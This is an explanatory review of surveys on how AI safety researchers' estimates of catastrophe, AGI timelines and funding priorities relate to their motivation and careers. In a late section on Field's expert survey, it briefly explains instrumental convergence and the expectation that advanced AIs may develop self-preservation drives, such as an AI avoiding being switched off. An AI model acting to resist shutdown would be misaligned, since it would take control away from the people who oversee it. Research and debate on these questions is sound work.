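# Survey evidence on how AI safety researchers' estimates of catastrophe relate to their motivation and careers

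## What would a link between risk estimates and careers look like?

AI safety is work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research, policy work and support for both. Alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. People in the field often state a risk estimate, or p(doom), which is their own probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad permanent outcome. The exact event and date differ from one survey to the next, as do the answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero.

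Many recruits to AI safety come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members are used to choosing careers by estimating how much good each option would do, so a number like p(doom) could plausibly influence their decisions. It could affect entry (starting AI safety work), effort (the amount and quality of the work a person does) and retention (staying in the field). Training programmes usually report retention as the share of former participants who still work on AI safety some time later. A high estimate could affect these outcomes differently. For example, it might lead someone to enter the field and then burn out within two years.

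### Four explanations for the same finding

Suppose a survey found that people with higher risk estimates were more likely to work on AI safety. At least four explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

The most obvious link is that a person's risk estimate changes their career. For example, a software engineer might read the arguments about AI risk, come to think catastrophe is more likely, and leave for a safety organisation. If this happens often, the estimates people give before any career step should help predict who takes one. Checking that requires a panel study, in which the same people are surveyed repeatedly, including those who leave. A cross-sectional survey, which collects each person's answers only once, cannot show whether the estimate or the career step came first. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) comes closer than most studies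 to the right design. It draws on interviews with 97 AI researchers to examine what helps predict whether a conversation about alignment still has an effect months later.

The career may also change the estimate. New recruits spend their days thinking about how AI could go wrong, work with colleagues who take the danger seriously, and have given up other jobs to be there, all of which could raise their estimates. Their estimates could also fall, for instance if they see a safety technique work better than expected. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers 44 people at organisations that work on AI risk and allows a comparison of estimates by employer. If one employer's staff gave higher estimates than another's, that employer might have hired people who were already worried, or the staff might have become worried after they arrived. Working on the risk can also change how people feel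 about it. Rodriguez (2026), summarising a podcast interview about the psychological toll of such work, mentions people who became less anxious once they had begun something concrete. Anxiety is different from a probability estimate, but one probably affects the other at least sometimes.

Temperament or social circle could drive both the estimate and the career, with neither affecting the other. Someone with many friends in EA hears both high estimates and news of job openings from them. A habitual worrier may give a high number and also feel drawn to work on dangers. In that interview, on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg listed several attractions of the work that require no particular p(doom): a sense of special knowledge, a source of meaning, and a community that shares the same ideas. Rodriguez, the host, added the wish to be admired. Researchers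 can test for some of this by measuring such third factors. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* records personality traits for about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers. If a third factor fully explains the link, persuading people to double their estimates would not change their careers.

The last possibility is that the link exists only among the people who happened to answer. This would be selection bias, which occurs when the people in a sample differ systematically from the people the question is about. In Field's survey, for example, most of the AI safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, while most of the mailing list consisted of authors from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A difference between safety researchers and other experts could therefore be partly a difference between people from that fellowship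 and people who publish at that conference.

### Why a higher estimate need not mean a stronger motive

Even if the estimate does change careers, the direction of the effect is uncertain. A simple model can help explain why. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe and *t* be tractability, meaning here the share of the risk that one person's career would remove. The career then lowers the probability of catastrophe by *p × t*, and someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe would value the career in proportion to that product.

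If *t* is the same at every level of risk, the product rises in proportion to *p*, and someone whose estimate is 95% has nineteen times as much reason to enter the field as someone whose estimate is 5%. But *t* may well depend on *p*. People who put catastrophe at 95% usually have a reason, perhaps that alignment is extremely hard or that no government will slow the companies down, and that reason also makes one more researcher look less useful. Suppose *t = k*(1 − *p*), where *k* is a constant. The value of the career is then *kp*(1 − *p*).

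| Risk estimate (*p*) | Value if *t = k* | Value if *t = k*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05*k* | 0.0475*k* |
| 25% | 0.25*k* | 0.1875*k* |
| 50% | 0.50*k* | 0.25*k* |
| 95% | 0.95*k* | 0.0475*k* |

Under the second assumption, the motive grows up to an estimate of 50% and then shrinks, until a person at 95% has no more reason to join than a person at 5%. A researcher who looked for a linear correlation across the whole range might find none, even though each person's estimate affected their choice. The formula for *t* is an assumption chosen to show how the relation could rise and then fall, not a finding about AI.

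It does have some theory behind it. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) uses the same expression for a different problem, the value of work to make the long-term future go very well. In its model, a unit of effort always shifts the log-odds of an outcome, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by the same amount α. The resulting change in probability is α*p*(1 − *p*), and dividing by *p* gives a proportional reduction of α(1 − *p*), which has the same form as the *t* above. Work that cut the odds of catastrophe by 1% would lower a 50% risk by about 0.25 percentage points, but a 5% or 95% risk by only about 0.05 points.

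Forethought also works out what happens when people are unsure of the true probability, which matters for interpreting surveys of p(doom). Its example is a campaign for a city bill with even odds of passing. Lobbying looks worthwhile if the council members are undecided, but much less so if the mayor has already settled the matter and the campaigners don't know which way. In the model, the expected gain from a unit of effort is α times the result of *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) minus the variance of *p*, where *p̄* is the average of the person's beliefs about *p*. Suppose two people both answer 50% on a survey, but one thinks the true risk is 50% and the other thinks it is either 5% or 95%, with equal chances. The variance for the second person is 0.2025, so the expected gain is 0.0475α, compared with 0.25α for the first. The first person therefore has about five times as strong a motive to act, even though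 both gave the same survey answer.

This argument has limits because α varies enormously between problems, as Forethought acknowledges, and the result for uncertain beliefs holds only if α does not depend on *p*. For AI safety, there are at least two reasons to think that tractability does not simply follow from *p*.

The value of a safety career also depends on how many people already work in the field. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an essay with a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own beliefs, assigns such a career a low value only in the unusual case where the field is well staffed, the work is very unlikely to help, and humanity is very likely to go extinct soon anyway. A reader objected that the calculation divided the whole field's chance of success by the number of researchers, which gives the average contribution. A newcomer should care about the marginal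 contribution, which is probably smaller, since 500 researchers may have well over half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. The same reader argued that if catastrophe is likely without any safety work, there is more risk for the work to remove, which is a reason to doubt the falling half of the curve.

The other is that safety work might do harm. Another reply to the essay suggested that the field could give decision-makers a false sense of security, or draw more people into building powerful systems. For someone who believes this, *t* is negative, and a higher estimate of the danger is a stronger reason to avoid that work.

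People may also set aside their overall risk estimate. Rodriguez describes thinking about the possible worlds in which the problem is tractable and acting as if the real world is one of them, because effort makes no difference where humanity is doomed from the start or was never in danger. Someone who reasons this way could raise their estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 60% without changing what they do.

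### How likely, how soon, and whether one's own work can help

The model separates two beliefs that surveys often conflate: how likely catastrophe is and how useful it is to work against it. A third belief is a person's timeline, their estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human work, will arrive.

A risk estimate with a deadline mixes likelihood with timing. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* gives its author's p(doom) as 2.76% over the next 15 years. Someone who expects AGI in 30 years could give a similar figure for the same 15 years and a far higher one for the century. The author supports AI safety work despite the low estimate, and a small *p* can still leave the product *p × t* large enough to act on. Timing also has its own effect on careers. A person who expects AGI within three years may see little point in a five-year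 doctorate, however high or low the risk.

Questions about attitudes add further ambiguity. Field asked experts whether they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". A respondent might disagree because AGI seems close, or because a distant danger still deserves attention. Field also asked when humanity should build AGI, which measures a preference, not a forecast. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, respondents rated how many resources each cause should receive, from none to top priority. A top rating for AI risks could reflect a high p(doom), a short timeline or a belief that money would help. It could also reflect a willingness to back long shots, which Pedersen and Moss asked about separately. And a respondent can think a cause deserves far more resources without having any relevant skills.

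People's career decisions depend most closely on whether they think their own work can help, and p(doom) is a poor measure of that belief. Two people might both give a p(doom) of 10%, one because they think the danger is grave but expect safety researchers to overcome most of it, and the other because they never thought the danger was serious. The first has a much stronger reason to become a safety researcher. A survey can distinguish them only if it specifies what the estimate should assume about future safety work, or asks respondents directly how much difference they expect to make.

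### What the main studies measure

Evidence on the link has to include a risk estimate and a career outcome for the same people, ideally with the estimate recorded first. Studies of working life tend not to include risk estimates. For example, Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, invited current and former workers on AI safety and other high-impact problems to describe the psychological difficulties of the work. The main questions, as Greenberg describes them, cover thoughts of leaving but not the probability of catastrophe. Studies of beliefs typically record, at most, a person's present job.

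| Study | Respondents | Belief about risk | Career outcome | Both in the same people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Existential risk from AI survey results* | 44 people at organisations working on AI risk | Numerical risk estimate | Current employer only | Partly, at one moment |
| Field | 111 AI experts | Agreement with statements; no numerical estimate | Current occupation only | Partly, at one moment |
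| Pedersen and Moss | About 1,850 people in the EA community | Priority rating for AI risks; no numerical estimate | None; self-rated engagement with EA | No |
| Clearer Thinking | Roughly 60 to 110 people, depending on the question | None among the main questions | Thoughts of leaving or cutting back; self-rated effectiveness | No |
| Gates | 97 AI researchers | Timelines and sympathy towards AI safety | Lasting effects of a conversation, months later | Partly, with a follow-up |

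## How likely do people working on AI safety think catastrophe is?

The most recent detailed figures come from February 2026, when the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees before the event. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, so most invitees already took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

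The median estimate was 25%, but respondents disagreed widely. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50% (the interquartile range). The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but there was a second cluster at 50% and above, and nine people (15%) gave 70% or more. These high answers pull the mean above the median.

This spread is wide enough to affect careers, at least in theory. If the value of a safety career is *p × t*, and tractability *t* is the same at every level of risk *p*, someone at 50% has about 3.6 times as much reason to pursue one as someone at 14%. If tractability shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, the ratio is about 2.1. Under this second assumption, a higher estimate would weaken the motive only above 50%, so a study of that effect in this group would have had at most about 15 people.

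The respondents also had different events in mind. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another excluded futures in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many human values. A third thought full extinction fairly hard to cause and was mostly worried about indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. That was a fair answer, because the question did not mention AI. The 25% is therefore an estimate of the risk from all causes and not quite a p(doom), although AI probably accounts for most of that risk for most people at this event.

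### Timelines and funding priorities

The summit's organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers chose to use it. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. About 22% of respondents gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and 73% did so for 2035. The definition includes manual work, and several respondents said this made their dates later. One said their date would have been one to three years earlier for computer-based jobs alone.

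People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between AGI date and risk estimate was weak (−0.25). Timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with 59 people the confidence interval just includes zero. The 2100 deadline probably did not create the link, since even the latest AGI date, 2045, leaves 55 years for a catastrophe. A more natural explanation is that a short timeline leaves researchers and governments less time to prepare. Respondents may also have picked up both beliefs from the same colleagues.

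Respondents with different timelines also differed on where money and effort should go. The organisers asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). For takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, the average was −0.14, a slight preference for less. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. There was much more support for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, with an average of +0.78 and 43 of the 59 wanting more resources for it. When respondents could pick up to three sub-fields for significant new investment, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

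So a group with a median risk estimate of 25% did not, on average, want to put more into the danger most closely associated with p(doom). This is consistent with respondents distinguishing the size of a risk from how much extra work on it would achieve. At least one respondent said they had rated problems by how neglected they seemed, because all of them deserved more support. The question was also ambiguous. Some people may have imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another, and others a growing one. The organisers published the results split by timeline but not by risk estimate, though the latter would have been more useful for understanding whether p(doom) affects priorities.

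### Why two surveys in 2021 got different answers

Comparing the 2026 median with older ones may not show that safety researchers have become more worried, because surveys of similar people can produce very different medians even in the same year. Two surveys from 2021 drew on overlapping groups, and one produced a median three times as high as the other.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, ran the survey behind *Existential risk from AI survey results*. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. The 44 who replied estimated how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", either because humanity did too little technical safety research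 or because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 people at several of the same organisations and at various smaller ones. They asked respondents for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, defined as the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. They also asked how respondents' estimates would change under two other conditions.

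| Survey | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Existential risk from AI survey results* | Far less valuable future, from too little safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| *Existential risk from AI survey results* | Far less valuable future, from AI systems not doing what deployers intended | 30% | About 40% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
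| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | The same, at any time, with no further work by EA and allied communities | 25% | 32% |
| Summit survey, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The median answer in Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's question about deployers' intentions. This is puzzling because their definition, unlike Bensinger's question, included disasters in which people misuse AI that works as intended, so they should have received higher answers.

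Part of the difference comes from who replied. Of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, five worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. The MIRI staff gave an average of 80% on the question about deployers' intentions. But the median is still 26% without MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer, so who replied cannot explain the whole difference.

The wording of the questions probably contributed too. A future can be wonderful and still be drastically less valuable than it could have been, as one of Bensinger's respondents pointed out. That respondent gave 20% as a compromise between this reading and one in which the world is destroyed. "Existential catastrophe" sounds much more like extinction, even when it is defined more broadly. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also had people choose from a list of probabilities, with 14 options below 10% and only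 two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. Bensinger let people write in any number, but warned that some of them knew he thought the risk was high and might have adjusted their answers accordingly.

Respondents were not randomly assigned between the two questionnaires, so it is impossible to say how much each factor mattered. But comments in Bensinger's survey show how much interpretation alone can change an answer. One person gave 50% on the question about deployers' intentions but said a narrower reading would lower it to about 15%. Another gave 56%, or 38% if they took the words literally. A third gave 20% on the question about too little research and 90% on the one about deployers' intentions, because they thought research was necessary but far from sufficient.

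Even Bensinger overestimated how worried his colleagues were. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%. On the closest question in his survey, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did so.

The most useful result on motivation comes from Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, who asked people to estimate the risk if nobody aligned with effective altruism, longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a priority) or the related rationality community did or funded any more AI safety and governance work. The mean estimate was 32%, compared with 23% for the world as respondents expected it to be. On average, they thought these communities' future efforts would reduce the risk by nine percentage points, or a little over a quarter.

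That is much closer than p(doom) to a measure of tractability, but it is still a belief about the work of thousands of people rather than one's own. People in the field may also overrate its value. The median fell from 25% to 10%, but a typical respondent may not have expected a 15-point reduction, because the median respondent may differ between the two questions.

### Pessimism about alignment research is not p(doom)

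In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, asked researchers how they thought the field was doing. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop say they found about 125 respondents, nearly all through a post on the forum LessWrong. They promised a $40 donation for each eligible respondent and gave $3,720 to AI safety organisations, which corresponds to 93 people. Most of the respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, though 18% were helping to lead an alignment organisation.

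Most respondents did not believe alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. They also doubted existing projects covered the range of plausible approaches well. Roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development.

It would be easy to read "not on track" as a high p(doom), but the two can come apart. Suppose *q* is the probability that researchers fail to solve alignment in time, *a* is the probability of catastrophe if they fail, and *b* is the probability of catastrophe if they succeed. Then

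p(doom) = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Someone might think researchers have a 70% chance of failing, but that governments would probably keep dangerous systems from being built. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 5%, this person's p(doom) is 15.5%. A colleague who is more optimistic about the research might put the chance of failure at only 30% but expect failure to be disastrous, with *a* at 80%. The colleague might also worry that a careless company would ignore the solution or a dictator would exploit it, and put *b* at 20%. The colleague's p(doom) would then be 38%, higher than the first person's despite the greater optimism about the research.

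Concerns like the colleague's are not far-fetched. One respondent to Bensinger's survey put the chance of catastrophe at 26% from too little safety research and 66% from AI not doing what its deployers intended. This was partly because the respondent thought that whoever builds the first transformative AI might apply an alignment solution badly or not at all.

AE Studio asked respondents for their own views and for their guess at what the community as a whole believed. Respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they thought the community was. This is compatible with thinking the field is not on track, since significant progress may still fall short of a solution.

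The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed also misjudged each other's timelines. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that most other alignment researchers did. Newcomers who adopt what they believe is the community's view could therefore plan around a shorter timeline than most of its members expect. The same could happen with p(doom), but AE Studio did not ask respondents for an estimate.

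### What the personality results can explain

AE Studio also gave respondents a standard questionnaire on five broad personality traits. Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion), openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap on neuroticism. A separate sample of about 250 people in the EA community who did not do technical alignment work showed the same pattern, and scored higher than the alignment researchers on conscientiousness and agreeableness. Fewer than 15% of either group had a strongly risk-taking temperament.

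AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to these causes. If so, temperament could lead people both to estimate a high risk and to work on safety. The survey is consistent with this but cannot test it, because it has no risk estimates and no comparison with people who considered the field and chose something else. Working on a frightening problem could also make people more anxious. The general-population scores came from the paper that validated the questionnaire, so differences in age or education could explain some of the gap.

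There is slightly better evidence that personality and values are related to beliefs about AI. AE Studio trained a simple statistical model to predict researchers' positions on alignment questions from their scores on the psychological scales, and the model did better than chance. The most useful predictor of support for pausing or slowing AI was how much weight a person placed on individual liberty. A study of p(doom) and careers would benefit from measuring such values, since they might affect which jobs people are willing to take, regardless of how high they think the risk is.

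### How wider AI researchers compare

AI researchers in general give lower estimates. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate how good or bad the long-run effects would be. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. The results appeared in a journal in 2025 and are still the latest published from this series of surveys. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer work in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that results from a 2024 edition should be out soon.

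The difference between 5% and the summit's 25% probably reflects a real difference in outlook, but the two figures also come from different years and cover different events. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues that asked specifically about AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median was 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts, and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Although the sample of specialists is tiny, their answer suggests that much of the summit's figure could come from permanent disempowerment and from causes other than AI.

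Grace and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen respondents, and found large effects on timelines. When people estimated the probability of human-level AI by certain years, their answers implied an even chance in 34 years. When others named the year by which they would give it a certain probability, their answers implied 17 years. The difference was larger still between two ways of describing the milestone. The combined forecast gave an even chance of AI outperforming people at all *tasks* by 2047, but of AI being able to take over all *occupations* only by 2116.

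Risk estimates were steadier. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. About 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, but only 47% did so when the question covered AI advances of any kind. The narrower question should have produced lower answers, because losing control of AI is just one way for it to cause a catastrophe. The gap is small enough to be chance, though naming a specific cause may also have made the danger easier to imagine.

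More than half of these researchers thought that getting advanced AI to do what people want, and not just what they literally ask for, was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But the researchers did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

A different kind of survey asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the survey's 4,260 responses, which the team collected in June and July 2024 from people who had published AI papers. It sorted the answers to this open question into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

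The open question measures which worry comes first, while the probability question measures how likely people think one particular outcome is. Someone can therefore give a substantial p(doom) and still name something else as their main worry. Imagine 100 researchers who all think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and is almost certain to spread misinformation. If they all named misinformation, because it is already happening, the share naming existential risk would be zero. If they all named extinction instead, because it would be so much worse, the share would be 100%. The median p(doom) would be 5% in both cases.

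The 3.4% also depends on how the researchers grouped the answers. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* points out that the survey's 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Adding the categories for advanced AI, general safety fears and disempowerment would bring the total to at most 12%, and probably less, because an answer could fall into several categories.

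O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities in surveys treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace and colleagues partly agree, warning that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting. The open question has an advantage for understanding careers, because people may be more likely to change jobs over something that already preoccupies them than over a probability they work out for a survey. But it would be a poor way to compare safety researchers with each other, because many would presumably name the same worry.

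### What has changed since February 2026

None of these surveys measures how people reacted to the rapid advances in AI during the rest of 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes large gains over the preceding year in AI's ability to work autonomously, carry out cyberattacks and speed up AI research. Safety researchers may have raised their estimates in response. Some may have lowered them, if they think AI will help with alignment or that governments are now more likely to act. There is no good way to tell without a new survey of the same people.

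*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers more broadly. More than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys used different questions, and neither question measures how much risk respondents see.

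In July 2026, 1,171 staff at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories also asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development if necessary. This worry extends well beyond a few individuals, but the number of signatures does not show what share of staff agree, because employees who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the statement. It also does not show how likely the signatories think catastrophe is, since someone could sign with a p(doom) of 2% or 80%.

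A few safety researchers have publicly described how large they think the risk is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% (Axios). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

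These statements are hard to compare with the summit's results. "Over 10%" and "at least 10%" are minimums, and Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years. He could give 15% or 70% for the period up to 2100 without contradicting it. People who speak out in public are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

One exchange shows how differently people can act on similar fears. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In response, Hubinger publicly backed the warning and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control, but he was still leading alignment research at Anthropic.

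## Are people who rate the risk higher more willing to work on it?

The people most involved in effective altruism (EA) tend to give AI risk a higher priority, and an older survey found the same of people who had worked at EA organisations. These studies recorded less specific beliefs than p(doom), such as how many resources AI risk deserves or whether an argument about it is valid. In the study with the best follow-up, nobody who reported doing something new at work had earlier expressed an interest in alignment research.

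### How the EA community rates AI risk

About 1,850 of the 2,078 respondents to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024* rated causes. AI risks tied for first with global health and poverty. About 35% of respondents called AI risks a top priority, and about 70% called them a top or near-top priority. For global health and poverty, the figures were 30% and about 70%.

In *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, which covers the 2022 survey, Elsey and Moss found that 26% of respondents gave their joint highest rating to a cause focused on the long-term future and one focused on the present, so a top rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone favors that cause over all others. About 600 people took part in a supplementary survey a year later. When asked to divide the community's resources, they gave an average of 23% to AI risks and 30% to global health and development.

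In 2024, people who described themselves as highly engaged with EA rated AI risks higher, and climate change and global health lower, than less engaged respondents did. Rethink Priorities then used multiple regression to estimate how ratings differed between people of the same age, gender, ethnicity, student status and year of getting involved in EA. High engagement was still associated with a higher rating for AI risks, and it was the strongest predictor of how people rated causes in general. A more flexible statistical model did not predict the ratings any better.

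The engagement scale may partly measure careers, so this result may not show that worried people become more committed. When the survey introduced the scale in 2019, its suggested criteria for the highest level included working at an EA organisation, according to Rethink Charity, which ran the survey at the time. In 2024, 42% of highly engaged respondents said their main approach to doing good was full-time work on an important cause, compared with 12% of the less engaged. Some of the link between engagement and AI ratings could therefore reflect a link between jobs and ratings, which could run in either direction.

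Respondents who gave AI risks a high rating were also more likely to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good, and to endorse being roughly risk-neutral even if that raised their chance of achieving nothing. These links were moderate, and stronger for AI than for other existential risks.

A risk-neutral person judges a project by its average result, so they value a 1% chance of saving a million lives as much as saving 10,000 for certain. They could give AI the top rating with a p(doom) of 2%, while someone who dislikes long shots could give it a middling rating with a p(doom) of 20%. The community is divided enough on these questions for this to matter. In 2022, 46% agreed with the statement about the long-term future and 37% disagreed, while 37% agreed with risk neutrality and 41% disagreed.

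A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone has a higher p(doom) or plans to work on AI risk. For example, a doctor who gives AI the top rating may intend to stay in medicine and donate.

### Do people with EA jobs rate AI risk higher?

Rethink Charity's report on careers in the 2019 survey comes closest to addressing this question. Rethink Charity divided respondents into 296 people who had worked at an EA organisation, 607 candidates who had applied to one or planned to work at one, and 1,610 others. The first two groups both gave their highest ratings to AI risk and cause prioritisation research. People who had worked at an EA organisation also rated AI risk higher than everyone else. For the causes they favoured, their odds of giving a higher rating were 1.4 to 2.7 times those of other respondents.

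Rethink Charity did not claim to know whether the priorities or the interest in these jobs came first, or whether deeper involvement in EA led to both.

The career measure is a poor fit too, because many EA organisations don't work on AI. A charity evaluator who recommends malaria nets counts as working at an EA organisation, while an alignment researcher at a large technology company might not. Rethink Charity also modelled who applied for these jobs and found that people who had attended EA Global, the movement's main conference, had nearly three times the odds of applying. But the model left out cause ratings, so the results don't show whether concern about AI made people more likely to apply.

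The 2019 survey shows a large gap between wanting a career and having one. Among respondents, 1,014 (58%) wanted to get more involved by pursuing a career in a cause that EA favours. Of the 1,206 who reported their experience, only 13 had at least three years of work or graduate study in technical AI safety. When asked what stopped them from getting more involved, 29% said too few jobs suited them and 23% said EA jobs were too hard to get. If jobs are that scarce, higher risk estimates could lead many more people to apply without much changing the number who enter the field.

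The planned reports from the 2024 survey do not include one on careers, although the survey asked about career strategies as well as causes. Comparing people's answers on these two topics would be an easy way to improve on the 2019 analysis. Rethink Priorities has also matched several hundred people's answers from 2022 and 2024 to study changes in their political views. An even better analysis might use these records to check whether those who rated AI risk highly in 2022 were more likely to move into full-time work on it by 2024. The main drawback is that Rethink Priorities could not match roughly three-quarters of the 2022 respondents, some of whom have presumably left the movement.

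### Does learning about AI safety make experts more concerned?

Outside EA, many experts say AI risk deserves attention but are not very worried about it. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. That position is reasonable, since a risk can be exaggerated in public and still deserve some attention, but it gives them little reason to change jobs.

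The 78% figure is also compatible with optimism about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of AI researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

Field found that experts' opinions tended to cluster around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own were more likely to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned. The clusters reflect which statements experts tended to agree with together, so an individual expert could hold some views from each.

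The experts who knew more about AI safety were somewhat more concerned. Field asked about several concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, an AI built to cure diseases and one built to make money would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither could finish its task otherwise. In the detailed results, 21% of experts knew this idea well or fairly well and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. The abstract instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

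Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field found a larger gap for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with it, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. However, only about 20 to 25 experts were familiar with it, so the 15% is three or four people.

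Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But concern could just as easily come first, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about how it might resist being switched off.

The few safety researchers in the sample could also account for most of the correlation. Their average scores in Field's results are all exact sevenths, so probably only seven of them answered those questions. Their agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If the safety researchers averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged about 1.1, the gap between the two groups would create a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other experts. These familiarity scores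 are assumptions, but they are not extreme for people who study the subject for a living.

Field ran an experiment that bears on whether information causes concern. The experts rated the same statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. These were an explanation of alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid account of near-term AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and, for the control group, a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but there was no statistically significant effect.

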